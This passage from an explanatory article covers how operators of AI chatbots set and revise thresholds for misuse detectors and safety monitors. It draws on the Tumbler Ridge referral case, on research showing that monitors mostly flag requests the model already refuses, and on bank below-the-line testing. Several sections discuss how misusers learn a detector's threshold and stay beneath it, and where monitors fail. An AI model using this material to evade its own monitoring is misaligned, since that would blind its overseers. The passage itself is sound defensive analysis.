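A useless detector has an H of 0 and a perfect one has an H of 1. In data on bank customers, Hand found that one model had the higher AUROC (0.591 against 0.567) but the lower H (0.035 against 0.038). The two measures can therefore rank models differently, but both models were barely better than guessing, so this example doesn't show that the difference matters much in practice.

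Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's conclusion depends on assuming that operators always use the best threshold for their costs. They considered an operator who instead picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. If every position on the horizontal axis of a cost curve is equally likely, the expected cost is

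1/4 + (1 − AUROC)/2.

The weights on costs are now the same for every detector, so the comparison is coherent. Even a perfect detector has an expected cost of 1/4, because the operator so often picks a bad threshold.

The mathematics is right on both sides. Flach and colleagues show that AUROC has a coherent interpretation, but it involves using the score of a randomly chosen conversation as the threshold, and nobody would want to run a detector that way. In the worked example, 99% of conversations score below A's threshold, so a threshold chosen at random would almost always flag more than 10,000 conversations a day. We would therefore learn very little about B, C or D from AUROC.

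Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) made a similar objection in a paper on when the AUROC is a suitable way to judge a detector. They accept that AUROC is coherent when an operator will review a fixed share of cases but doesn't yet know what share. AUROC then treats every share as equally likely, from almost none to almost all. That assumption doesn't suit a team that can review 500 conversations out of a million, because the team already knows its share will be at most 0.05%.

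Flach and colleagues' criticism of the H-measure is more convincing. They show that it is a variant of the area under the cost curve, and that Hand's standard weights are no less arbitrary than equal ones. Those weights, 6c(1 − c), are symmetric, so half of the weight falls on cost ratios below 1, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Only 2.3% falls on ratios between 10 and 1,000.

Researchers studying rare events noticed the problem, including two who wrote to Hand about data with base rates of 2.4% and 0.032%. Hand and Anagnostopoulos responded in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) by proposing new standard weights that peak where the cost ratio equals the number of harmless cases per harmful case. They argue that errors on the rarer kind of case are usually more serious, as in card fraud. In the worked example, the weights peak at a ratio of 4,999,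 but they are so spread out that a quarter of the total weight falls on ratios below 1 and only 17% falls between 10 and 1,000.

The H-measure's developers admit that the choice of weights will always be arbitrary to some extent, and they prefer that people use their own estimate. They express that estimate as a beta distribution with parameters 1 + (k − 2)·g and 1 + (k − 2)·(1 − g), where g is the best guess for c and a higher k means more confidence in it. With a best guess of 100 for the cost ratio and k = 102, more than 99% of the weight falls on ratios between 10 and 1,000. Operators can answer their question with this version of the H-measure, but mostly not with the standard one.

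Even then, the H-measure assumes that operators can find the best threshold for every cost ratio. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) describes a measure that equals H, after rescaling, when the detector's probabilities are accurate, but also penalises inaccurate probabilities. This measure is more realistic for operators who apply the cut-off formula without enough harmful cases to check it. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend first deciding how to set the threshold, given what is known about the costs, and then comparing detectors by their expected loss under that method.

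*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) treats the H-measure as extending a measure for known costs to uncertain ones. But an operator who knows the plausible range of cost ratios can compare detectors within that range. Hand himself made this point with Adams in 1999, in a passage that Drummond and Holte quote. They wrote that if two ROC curves cross and the true cost ratio is known to lie on one side of the crossing, a summary over all possible ratios "would be worthless".

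### When people disagree about values

If people are unsure what a missed detection leads to, more data can narrow the range of plausible costs. It can't settle a disagreement between people who expect the same consequences but care about them differently. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Patients who all want to survive may still disagree about how bad it would be to live with that side effect, and a trial that measures how often it happens can't determine how much a particular man should mind it.

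A doctor can set a different threshold for each patient, because the same patient bears the harm from both false alarms and missed detections. This rarely works for misuse monitoring, where whoever sets the threshold is trading one person's losses against another's.

Some of these disputes arise because people have different responses to an alarm in mind. A user who names a ratio of 10 may be imagining a ban, while a victim who names 1,000 may be imagining a quick review.

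Suppose that, for the same action, users say 10, the operator says 100 and possible victims say 1,000. There are several ways to settle on a threshold:

| Method | Resulting ratio or limit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of the ratios | 370 | A |
| Average on a logarithmic scale | 100 | B |
| Average of the probability cut-offs | 28 | B |
| Priority to users | 10 | C |
| Priority to possible victims | 1,000 | A |
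| Cap on false alarms | 0.1% | B |

The choice of average can decide the outcome. The mean also rewards upward exaggeration. If the victims' representative said 10,000 instead of 1,000, the mean would rise from 370 to 3,370, whereas users could lower it only to 367 by saying zero. The median would stay at 100 in both cases. But any average replaces the disagreement with one number that may not reflect anybody's view, and makes it harder to see that someone decided to count the three groups equally. A service may have millions of harmless users and a few hundred victims, who stand to lose much more.

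Giving one group priority at least makes clear whose interests come first. Victims have a strong claim if the harm is severe and permanent, and users have one because they did nothing wrong and gain little from the alarms. But this method hides the burden on everyone else. Choosing A over B for the victims' sake prevents 40 misses a day and subjects 9,000 more harmless conversations to whatever an alarm triggers. Operators who give a group priority should publish both numbers. They also need to cap the ratio a group can name, because any ratio above 49,500 would mean flagging everything. If nobody discusses priority, the operator usually applies its own ratio, since it sets the threshold.

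A cap set by rule protects each harmless user to the same degree, and outsiders can check whether the company keeps to it. It also ends the argument about cost ratios, but only because the cap implies a ratio without stating it. Li and colleagues describe a similar practice among researchers who can't put real costs on errors, who try different cost figures until the more serious error falls below a target rate. The final figure reflects only the target, so nobody should cite it as an estimate of what an error costs.

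In this example, I would be wary of any method that selects A or C, because each group could accept B as a compromise. B is the operator's first choice and the second choice of both users and victims. By the users' own ratio, B's cost is 23% higher than C's, while A's is nearly eight times C's. By the victims' own ratio, B's cost is about twice A's.

Sometimes no threshold is acceptable to everyone. If users insist on a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% and victims insist on a detection rate of at least 80%, none of the four thresholds meets both demands. The operators then need a better detector, or a milder response to alarms so that users would accept more false ones.

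## Why the right threshold changes after deployment

Even a threshold that everyone accepts can become the wrong one after launch. The costs of the errors may change, harmful cases may become more or less common, or the detector may start giving cases different scores. What operators should do then depends on how they set the threshold in the first place:

| Change | Threshold set from costs | Threshold set from a false-alarm limit |
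|---|---|---|
| A miss becomes more costly | Lower it | Keep it, unless someone loosens the limit |
| Misuse becomes more common | Lower it | Keep it |
| Harmless cases score higher | Recalculate it, though it may stay the same | Raise it until the false-alarm rate is within the limit again |

### When the costs change

If the ratio of missed-detection cost to false-alarm cost doubles, the odds of harm at which an alarm becomes worthwhile halve, for example from 1:100 to 1:200. The ratio can change because the harm changes, an alarm triggers a different action, or people learn that their estimate was wrong.

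OpenAI had to reconsider its estimate after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Its threshold was a rule that people apply, not a cut-off on a score. The Republic reported that OpenAI tells the police about a user if the case involves "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Nobody can draw an ROC curve for such a rule, but loosening it has the same effect as lowering a threshold, because the police hear about more real attackers and also about more people who would never have hurt anyone.

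In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Its vice president of global policy explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). About a dozen employees had debated the case, and some had urged their leaders to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard.

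On February 10, 2026, the user shot and killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the shooting. It also discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. The ban had prevented less than it seemed to, which strengthens the case for also telling the police.

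In a letter dated February 26, O'Leary described a looser rule that now lets reviewers refer a user who never mentions a target, a means or a time. OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. The shooting was apparently not the only reason for the change, because O'Leary wrote that the company began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If the looser rule was in force before February, it still came after reviewers had dealt with the account in June. A lower threshold catches past cases only if someone reviews them again.

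After the shooting, OpenAI promised to keep revising the rule and to periodically reassess its automated systems' thresholds. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026), published in April, describes the current process. Automated systems flag an account, and trained reviewers read the conversation in context. The most serious cases get a longer investigation using structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk.

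### Referrals without a false-alarm rate

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police or other authorities. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the looser rule increased referrals or how many referrals were mistaken.

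O'Leary writes that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, so the company referred roughly one user in a million, or fewer. Even if every referral was a mistake, the false-alarm rate per user was tiny. But any share of the referrals, from none to all, could have been mistakes, and each mistake can do a lot of harm.

OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and it linked to a news report about a farmer in Brazil who was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have put an innocent man in custody.

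Privacy is the main objection to a looser rule. The Standard reports that OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks because broader alerts could cause unintended harm. People discuss violence with ChatGPT because they are angry, frightened, or writing fiction, and a looser rule sends more of these conversations to the police. Users may also stop confiding in the chatbot if they expect it to report them. A count of false alarms omits this harm because it affects people who never trigger an alarm.

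More information may come out. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, but OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI has also promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not said which figures the reports will contain.

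### Learning a cost or reacting to a miss

Everyone at OpenAI presumably knew before February 2026 how terrible a school shooting is. The company could still learn from the case how often users like this one become violent, but a single case should usually change that estimate only moderately.

Suppose a company has banned 10,000 accounts for violent conversations that fell short of its referral rule, and one of those users later killed someone. The company then bans another 1,000, and a second user kills someone. The estimated risk per account rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 11,000, or 1 in 5,500, so the expected cost of not referring such a user rises by a factor of about 1.8. In the worked example, the same increase would raise the cost ratio from 100 to about 180. B would still be the best threshold, because A becomes better only above 225. A company with a shorter record should change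 its estimate more.

Operators who react to each visible error will probably end up with too many alarms, because missed attacks make the news and most people whom a company wrongly reports have little reason to publicise it. Before changing a threshold, operators should therefore write down which estimate has changed, by how much, and how many extra false alarms the new threshold will cause.

A miss can also show that reviewers were looking for the wrong signs. OpenAI's new rule is based on the assumption that people who plan violence don't always state a target, a means and a time. One case is enough to show that this can happen, but the Tumbler Ridge case may not be an example. *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter’s conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026) describes a complaint in which the husband of one victim alleges that the user was discussing attacks on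 real places by May 2025, the month before the ban. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the reviewers may have applied the old rule badly, and loosening it would only partly solve the problem.

The shooting also changed what a miss costs OpenAI. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the company faces 41 lawsuits. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. One plaintiff compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who in California has a duty to protect people threatened by a patient. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that it had no duty to warn anyone.

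If the plaintiffs win, each miss will cost OpenAI more, although the harm to victims stays the same. That could lead the company to lower a threshold it had set too high because it ignored other people's losses. It could also lead the company to set the threshold too low if victims of a missed attack can sue but people it wrongly reports cannot.

Adding a milder action is often better than lowering the threshold for a harsh one. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such chats (Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*). Wrongly ending a chat does far less harm than wrongly prompting a police investigation, so its threshold can be much lower. For teenagers, ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons even without signs of violent intent. This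 is equivalent to flagging every such request, which makes sense only if losing the answer does a teenager very little harm.

### When misuse becomes more or less common

The best threshold also changes with the base rate. Here are the daily costs in the worked example at a cost ratio of 100, with the same detector and about a million conversations a day:

| Misuse cases a day | A | B | C | D | Best threshold |
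|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,200 | 1,600 | 1,300 | 1,710 | C |
| 200 | 12,000 | 7,000 | 12,100 | 17,010 | B |
| 2,000 | 30,000 | 61,000 | 120,100 | 170,010 | A |

When misuse is rarer, lowering the threshold adds the same number of false alarms but finds fewer harmful cases. With 20 cases a day, lowering the threshold from C to B adds 900 false alarms and only six detections, or 150 false alarms per detection. That isn't worthwhile at a cost ratio of 100. With 2,000 cases a day, even lowering it further from B to A is worthwhile at that ratio.

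The cost formula multiplies the base rate by the cost of a miss, so making misuse ten times as common has the same effect on the best threshold as making each miss ten times as costly. B remains the best of the four candidates from 30 to 450 cases a day, so operators don't need to react to small fluctuations. They should respond faster to increases than to decreases, because keeping B costs 31,000 a day more than the best threshold if misuse rises to 2,000 cases a day, but only 300 more if it falls to 20.

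If the detector outputs probabilities, the 1% cut-off stays the same, but operators must reapply Elkan's base-rate correction. If misuse becomes ten times as common, a conversation the detector scores at 0.1% has a real probability of about 1%, so it should trigger an alarm. The correction fails if the increase comes from a new kind of misuse, because the detection rate has probably changed too.

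A fixed number of reviewers can push the threshold in the wrong direction. With 200 misuse cases a day, the operators' 500 daily reviews cover everything above C and a third of the conversations between C and B. With 2,000 cases, about 900 conversations score above C, so the 500 reviews don't cover even those. The reviewers would find about 460 cases, and about 85% of the next conversations in the queue would also be misuse. The effective threshold has therefore risen when the costs justify a lower one. The operators need more reviewers, or an automatic action for the conversations nobody has time to read.

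The base rate of AI-written text, for example, rose quickly. Thorat and Caines (2025) note in *DACTYL* that before 2022, developers collecting data to train language models hardly had to worry about such text, because few people used these models. They cite an estimate that about one in five Google reviews may be AI-written.

Suppose a detector catches 84% of AI-written reviews and flags 0.66% of human ones. Only about 11% of its alarms are correct if one review in 1,000 is AI-written, but about 97% are correct if one in five is. A website that rejected this threshold when AI-written reviews were rare might want an even lower one once they become common. It would also have to check whether the detector still works, since newer models write differently.

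### When harmless cases get different scores

Thresholds can also fail when the users or their topics change, even if the costs and the base rate stay the same. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set thresholds for seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection.

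Karne filtered both collections the same way, and neither was supposed to contain misuse. But 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts, and more than a quarter of the LMSYS prompts contained placeholders for deleted personal details. A service whose traffic changed in this way would get two to four times as many false alarms at the same threshold. Similarly, Gao's certified thresholds failed because the clean cases came from different tasks than the test cases.

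Operators with a false-alarm limit have to raise the threshold, which causes more missed detections. To flag only 1% of the LMSYS prompts, Karne needed thresholds that flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts. One monitor, WildGuard, then missed 258 of 344 harmful requests, up from 177.

Operators who minimise cost may not need to change the threshold when false alarms increase. Suppose false alarms triple at every threshold in the worked example. At a cost ratio of 100, A now costs 32,000 a day, B 9,000, C 12,300 and D 17,030. B is still the best choice, although it raises 3,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Operators with a false-alarm limit of 0.1% would have to switch to C, at a higher total cost. They should keep to the limit if they promised it to users, but reconsider it if it was only a stand-in for costs they couldn't estimate.

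Sometimes a detector performs so badly after deployment that changing the threshold can't fix it. Thorat and Caines trained two kinds of detector for AI-written text, which performed about equally well on student essays from their own dataset. They then tested both on essays from other sources. The best detector of the first kind flagged 84.16% of AI-written essays and 0.66% of human ones. Among detectors of the second kind, the one with the lowest false-alarm rate flagged 85.72% of AI-written essays and 91.41% of human ones. Because it flagged human essays more often than AI-written ones, a school using it would have needed a different detector. The school could not have predicted this from the original test, where the second kind had done slightly better.

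### Detections that prevent no harm

The AI model refuses many harmful requests. If an alarm only blocks the request, catching one that the model would have refused prevents no harm, but it still counts toward the detection rate.

Karne measured how much this matters. He sent 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, eight times each, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. In the version of the test where the model answered most often, it answered 340 requests and refused 307. Some of the monitors did much worse on the answered requests, at thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts:

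| Monitor | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |

The first four monitors are language models that read only the text of a request, while the linear probe reads Gemma's internal activations. Karne found that the monitors and Gemma rely on similar signs of harm, so they tend to miss the same requests. Operators who treat a monitor and Gemma's own refusals as independent defences will underestimate how much harm gets through. The probe missed 57% of requests and Gemma answered 53%, so about 30% would get past both if the two were independent, but about 42% did.

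For most monitors, the gap between detection rates for refused and answered requests was wider at stricter thresholds. The linear probe caught refused requests 3.2 times as often as answered ones when it could flag 1% of harmless prompts, and 13.5 times as often when it could flag only 0.1%. Even when monitors could flag 10% of harmless prompts, every one caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones.

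Suppose the model in the worked example refuses half of the 200 harmful requests, and that B catches 90 of the refused ones and 50 of the answered ones. B still detects 70% of the harmful requests, but it stops only half of those that would have done harm. At a cost ratio of 100, having no detector now costs 10,000 a day and B costs 6,000, a saving of 40%. Operators who treated every miss as harmful would calculate a saving of 65%.

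An alarm about a request the model would refuse can still be useful if it leads someone to examine the account, because the user may try again. According to the Tumbler Ridge complaint, ChatGPT at first refused to discuss an attack on a shopping mall, but wrote 67 more replies in the same conversation when the user persisted. An early alarm about the refused request could have helped there. Karne argues that catching such a request "adds nothing", which is true if the alarm only blocks the request but too strong if someone then examines the account.

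The exact percentages may not apply to other services. Karne tested single requests in English and used publicly available monitors, which may differ from those large AI companies use. But operators can easily repeat the measurement by sending the model their own test requests and calculating the detection rate only for those it answers.

### When developers update the model or the detector

An update to the monitored model can invalidate a threshold even if the detector and the users stay the same. Karne repeated the test with a different model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the 647 requests, compared with 340 for the first model. The text-only monitors gave the requests the same scores, because their scores don't depend on the model. But if the monitors missed both models' answered requests at similar rates, a miss was about 1.4 times as likely to lead to a harmful answer with Qwen3-32B.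 An operator who switched to a model that answers more of these requests should use a higher cost ratio and might need a lower threshold.

A more capable model can make a missed detection more harmful because its answers are more useful to an attacker. If a new model refuses harmful requests more reliably, fewer misses lead to harm, and the threshold can be higher. Both changes often come in the same release, so operators have to measure how often the new model answers harmful requests rather than guess which change matters more.

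If a detector reads a model's answers or internal activations, replacing the model can directly change the detector's scores. The new model may write longer answers, which gives the detector more chances to find something suspicious. Its activations also have different meanings, so developers need to retrain any probe that reads them. They then need to choose the retrained probe's threshold from scratch, even if the old and new probes both report scores between 0 and 1.

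Retraining the detector also changes the right threshold. In one experiment, Karne trained a copy of Qwen3Guard on harmful requests and on safe requests that contained words associated with harm, but on no ordinary chats. The new version gave 7% to 11% of ordinary harmless prompts a score near 1. To flag only 1% of such prompts, he had to raise the threshold to 0.9995, and the detector then caught only 40% of the answered requests in the test set.

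A version trained on a better mix of harmful and harmless examples caught 89% of these requests, up from 24%, while still flagging about 1% of ordinary prompts. Moving the old threshold would have improved detection far less at the same false-alarm rate. However, the new version flagged 9.4% of harmless questions containing a violent word, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), up from 0.4%. Programmers would have noticed this increase, even though the overall false-alarm rate did not show it.

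Operators should treat a threshold as specific to one detector, one monitored model and one kind of traffic. If any of these changes, operators need a new clean sample and a new estimate of the detection rate on requests that the model answers.

### When people adapt to the threshold

People who misuse a service can change their behavior in response to a detector's threshold, unlike a faulty engine. Someone who learns roughly where the threshold is can keep their activity just below it. The detector will then perform worse than it did on past cases, because most of those came from people who didn't know the threshold.

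Suppose 50 of the 200 people who misuse the service each day learn to stay below B. Past data suggest that B misses 60 cases a day, but it now misses 95: all 50 who adapted and 45 of the others. If each miss still does the same damage, B's daily cost rises from 7,000 to 10,500.

Recalculating the threshold from the new data can give the wrong answer. If the 50 people would also stay below A, lowering the threshold from B to A adds 9,000 false alarms and only 30 detections, or 300 false alarms per detection instead of 225. This makes A look worse than before, but the detection count leaves out a benefit: to stay below A, these people may have to ask for help that is less dangerous.

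Suppose the cost ratio is 200, with costs measured in false alarms, and someone who stays just below A does half as much damage as someone who stays just below B. Moving to A then prevents 5,000 of damage by the 50 people who adapted, plus 6,000 through the 30 extra detections. The total of 11,000 exceeds the 9,000 extra false alarms, although the 6,000 alone would not. But if people can do just as much damage with a low score, lowering the threshold won't reduce the damage they do, and the operators need a detector that measures something else.

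In game theory, this situation is a leader–follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The operator commits to a threshold, and the attacker observes it and chooses the most profitable response. The ordinary cost formula treats attackers' behaviour as fixed. The operator should instead work out how attackers would respond to each threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest cost after that response. Shah and colleagues took a similar approach to alert queues when they retrained their algorithm against a simulated attacker that had learned its weaknesses.

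Game theory also suggests checking some cases below the threshold at random. With a fixed cut-off, someone who stays below it runs no risk at all. Suppose random checks catch a misuser with probability q, success is worth g to that person, and getting caught costs L. Misuse stops being worthwhile when q·L is greater than (1 − q)·g, which happens when q is above

g / (g + L).

If getting caught is nine times as bad for someone as succeeding is good, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter misuse. No team could randomly review 10% of a million conversations, but the chance of being caught grows for people who keep misusing the service. If reviewers spend 100 of their 500 daily reviews on random conversations that score between B and A, they read about 1.1% of the conversations in that range. Someone who has one such conversation a day for 90 days then has a 63% chance of having at least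 one reviewed.

When chosen at random, the 100 reviews find fewer than one case of misuse a day instead of about six. Random checks are worthwhile only if the fear of getting caught keeps enough people from misusing the service, or if operators need the information for another purpose. They can't deter someone who doesn't care about the consequences, such as an attacker who expects to die.

Keeping the threshold secret slows attackers' adaptation but makes it harder for outsiders to check how the company treats innocent users. Notifying users when a detector has intervened helps those flagged by mistake, but it also gives attackers a clue about the threshold. Since silent false alarms do more harm than visible ones, operators should usually show the notice anyway and plan for the threshold to become known.

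Some researchers doubt that detectors of AI-written text can work at all, because people who want to avoid detection can adapt to each new one. Thorat and Caines reply that researchers have been in a similar race with the makers of social media bots since 2010 and have not given up. They think a detector only has to work for a considerable time, as long as its developers keep looking for weaknesses before attackers find them. Their example is Pangram Labs, which retrains its detector on texts it misclassifies. On Thorat and Caines's test set, Pangram's detector did considerably better than every other ready-made detector. This is encouraging, but the detectors also differ in other ways, so one comparison can't show how much the retraining helped. Retraining also changes the detector's scores, so developers have to set a new threshold each time.

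## Checking and revising a threshold in service

Operators can't tell that a threshold has become wrong unless they know how many errors it produces. They can count false alarms easily because reviewers read the alarms, but most misses stay unknown because nobody reads the conversations that pass. At threshold B in the worked example, reviewers read 1,140 conversations a day and find that 1,000 are harmless, while the 60 misses are among the 998,860 conversations that nobody reads.

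### Why reviewed alarms push the threshold up

Operators who retune a threshold using only reviewed alarms can estimate the effect of raising it but not of lowering it. At B, they can count the 900 false alarms that moving up to C would remove and the 60 detections it would lose. The 40 cases that moving down to A would catch are missing from the reviewed alarms because they raise no alarm at B.

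A temporary fluctuation can raise the threshold permanently. Suppose the operators have a cost ratio of 20, at which threshold B is slightly better than C. For one month, the conversations that score between C and B include 40 cases of misuse a day instead of 60. This raises the number of false alarms per detection in that range from 15 to 22.5, above the cost ratio, so the operators move to C. When the number of cases returns to 60 a day, nobody notices, because reviewers no longer read conversations with those scores.

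The usual statistics make raising the threshold look like an improvement. Precision rises from 12% to 44%, and because operators know only about the misuse they caught, their detection rate appears to be 100% at both thresholds. Complaints add to the pressure to raise the threshold, since they come from wrongly flagged users and not from undetected misusers. A missed case that makes the news creates pressure to lower it.

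Researchers who use AI to label data also overlook misses if they check only flagged records. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a label that marks job postings as remote, and notes that earlier work used only flagged records to correct for false positives. In its data, misses caused all of the bias. Removing the misses brought the estimate to 0.153, against a true value of 0.150. This result covers one label in one dataset, and false positives may matter more elsewhere, but researchers can find out only by reading some of the unflagged records.

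If an alarm blocks something automatically, the operators cannot tell whether the alarm was false. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes this problem in fraud detection. A bank never learns whether a payment it refused was fraudulent, but it eventually learns of frauds among the payments it approved. If the bank records every refused payment as fraud, its data will show no false alarms and the threshold may drift down.

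### Sampling below the threshold

To find misses, someone has to read conversations that raised no alarm. Picking them at random from everything below B is very inefficient, because only about one in 16,600 is misuse. Operators would have to read about 50,000 to expect to find three cases. At Morin and Moore's pace and price, this would take one analyst 735 working days and cost about $494,000, with a 5% chance of finding none.

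Sampling just below the threshold, where most of the misses are, takes much less work. Each day, 9,040 conversations score between A and B, and 40 of them are misuse. A random sample of 1,000 from the 9,040 should contain about four cases, and one analyst can read the sample in three weeks.

Operators can combine samples from several score bands into one estimate. For each band, they multiply the share of misuse in the sample by the number of conversations in the band, and then they add up the results:

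estimated misses = sum over bands of (conversations in the band × misuse found / conversations read).

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations from each of two score bands and find four cases of misuse in the upper band and none in the lower.

| Band | Conversations a day | Actual misses | Found in 1,000 | Estimated misses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | 9,040 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 10 to 92 |
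| Below A | 989,820 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 3,600 |

The estimate is 36 misses a day, but the true number is 60. Operators are very unlikely to find any of the 20 cases below A, because they would have to read about 150,000 conversations from that band to expect three. If one case of misuse did turn up among the 1,000 conversations, it would distort the estimate even more, adding 990 misses a day to it.

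Operators can choose between A and B without reading the lower band, since both thresholds miss everything in it. They need that band only to state a detection rate for the whole service. The upper sample suggests that moving to A would add 249 false alarms per extra detection, with a 95% interval from about 97 to 916. If a missed detection costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, operators can be fairly confident that B is better, although they have found only four cases. If it costs 300 times as much, they would have to read more before choosing.

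*PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for checking content quality, uses the same method with a weight for each item. An item that had probability q of being audited counts as 1/q items. In the example, a case found between A and B counts as about nine, and a case found below A counts as 990. The system limits extreme weights so that one case doesn't dominate the estimate, but this can make the estimate too low.

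*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) points out that audits aimed at suspicious cases give a biased picture even when nothing has changed, and corrects for this using the known probability of choosing each case. The correction works only if operators record those probabilities. An analyst who reads whatever looks interesting may find more misuse, but can't work out how much there is overall.

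Reviewers also have to recognise misuse when they read it. Only one in 226 conversations between A and B is misuse, so the low-prevalence effect could be strong. If reviewers missed 30%, as the radiologists did, they would find about three of the four cases in the sample. Sampling also reduces users' privacy, because strangers read about 996 harmless conversations that triggered no alarm. Operators should keep the samples small and remove names where they can.

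### Planted cases, delayed outcomes and outside reports

Other methods can find misses with very low scores, but each leaves something out.

| Method | What it can estimate | What it can't estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sample just below the threshold | Misses there, and what a lower threshold would catch | Misses far below the threshold |
| Planted cases | Detection rate for known kinds of misuse | How common misuse is, or detection of unknown kinds |
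| Delayed outcomes | Misses that lead to visible harm | Recent misses, and false alarms among blocked cases |
| Outside reports | Which kinds of misuse get through | The total number of misses |

Operators plant cases by sending their own harmful requests through the live service, then count the alarms. If 140 of 200 requests trigger one, the estimated detection rate for such requests is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 76%. This also tests whether the alarms reach a reviewer. But the result depends on which requests the operators write. Google's probe missed between 2.4% and 42% of attacks, depending on the kind of attack, so a test team could get any average in that range by changing the mix.

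Delayed outcomes work well for card fraud, because customers report payments they didn't make. After some weeks, the bank knows about most of its misses, even those with low scores. It can also learn about its false alarms by approving a small random share of the low-value payments it would otherwise refuse. If it approves 1% of them, each approved payment represents 100 that were flagged. No company could let through a random share of suspected plans for violence in the same way. For many kinds of AI misuse, the operator also never sees a delayed outcome, because the harm happens elsewhere and nobody traces it back to a conversation.

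Outside reports from victims, police, journalists and researchers can give a rough detection rate. If outsiders report 20 cases of misuse and the detector had already flagged 14 of them, the estimate is 70%. This is probably too high, because blatant misuse is easier for both outsiders and the detector to notice.

### How banks test their thresholds

Banks face the same problem when they look for money laundering, because there is often no victim to report it. Monitoring software raises an alert when a customer's transactions exceed a threshold. An investigator then looks for an innocent explanation, and if they find none, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the government.

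Banks check a threshold by examining samples of cases just above and just below it, which is called above-the-line and below-the-line testing. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, lists this among the common methods. The bank can raise the threshold if hardly any of the cases just above it are worth reporting, and should lower it if many of the cases just below it are.

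The probability cut-off, about 1% at a cost ratio of 100, is the benchmark for the share of misuse in both samples. In the worked example, misuse makes up 6.25% of conversations just above B and 0.44% of those just below it, so B passes both tests because the first share is above the cut-off and the second is below it. Banks need a target like this to interpret their results, but HKMA notes that there is no standard method for setting thresholds.

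A bank can also run the test properly and ignore the result. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, FinCEN, describes how U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its software could raise. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), the bank cut the monthly cap on one of its tools from 1,500 alerts in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. In 2012, with over $340 billion in assets, it still had only about 30 investigators.

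Starting in 2007, U.S. Bank tested samples of transactions just below the caps on some of its alerts. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested in the past year had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). (The Justice Department gives a range of 30% to 80%.) At 50%, each extra detection adds only one false alarm on average. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012. It acted as if missing a suspicious transaction were no worse than wasting one investigation. FinCEN later imposed a penalty of $185 million.

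The bank eventually had to re-examine some of its old transactions. This produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 SARs, on transactions worth $719 million. About 9% of the alerts led to a SAR, far below the 50% in the earlier tests. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the re-examination also covered other periods and other failings. But one would expect a lower share further below the threshold, so operators shouldn't apply the result from one band to everything below it.

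Small samples were enough to reveal the problem at U.S. Bank. In 2014, a consultant looked at 68 accounts below one set of caps and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). In a sample from below another cap, the figure was 21 out of 97 (22%). Even the lower ends of the 95% intervals, about 27% and 14%, are high. In the worked example, the share between A and B is 0.44%, so samples of this size would usually contain none.

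Below-the-line testing has several weaknesses even when a bank takes it seriously:

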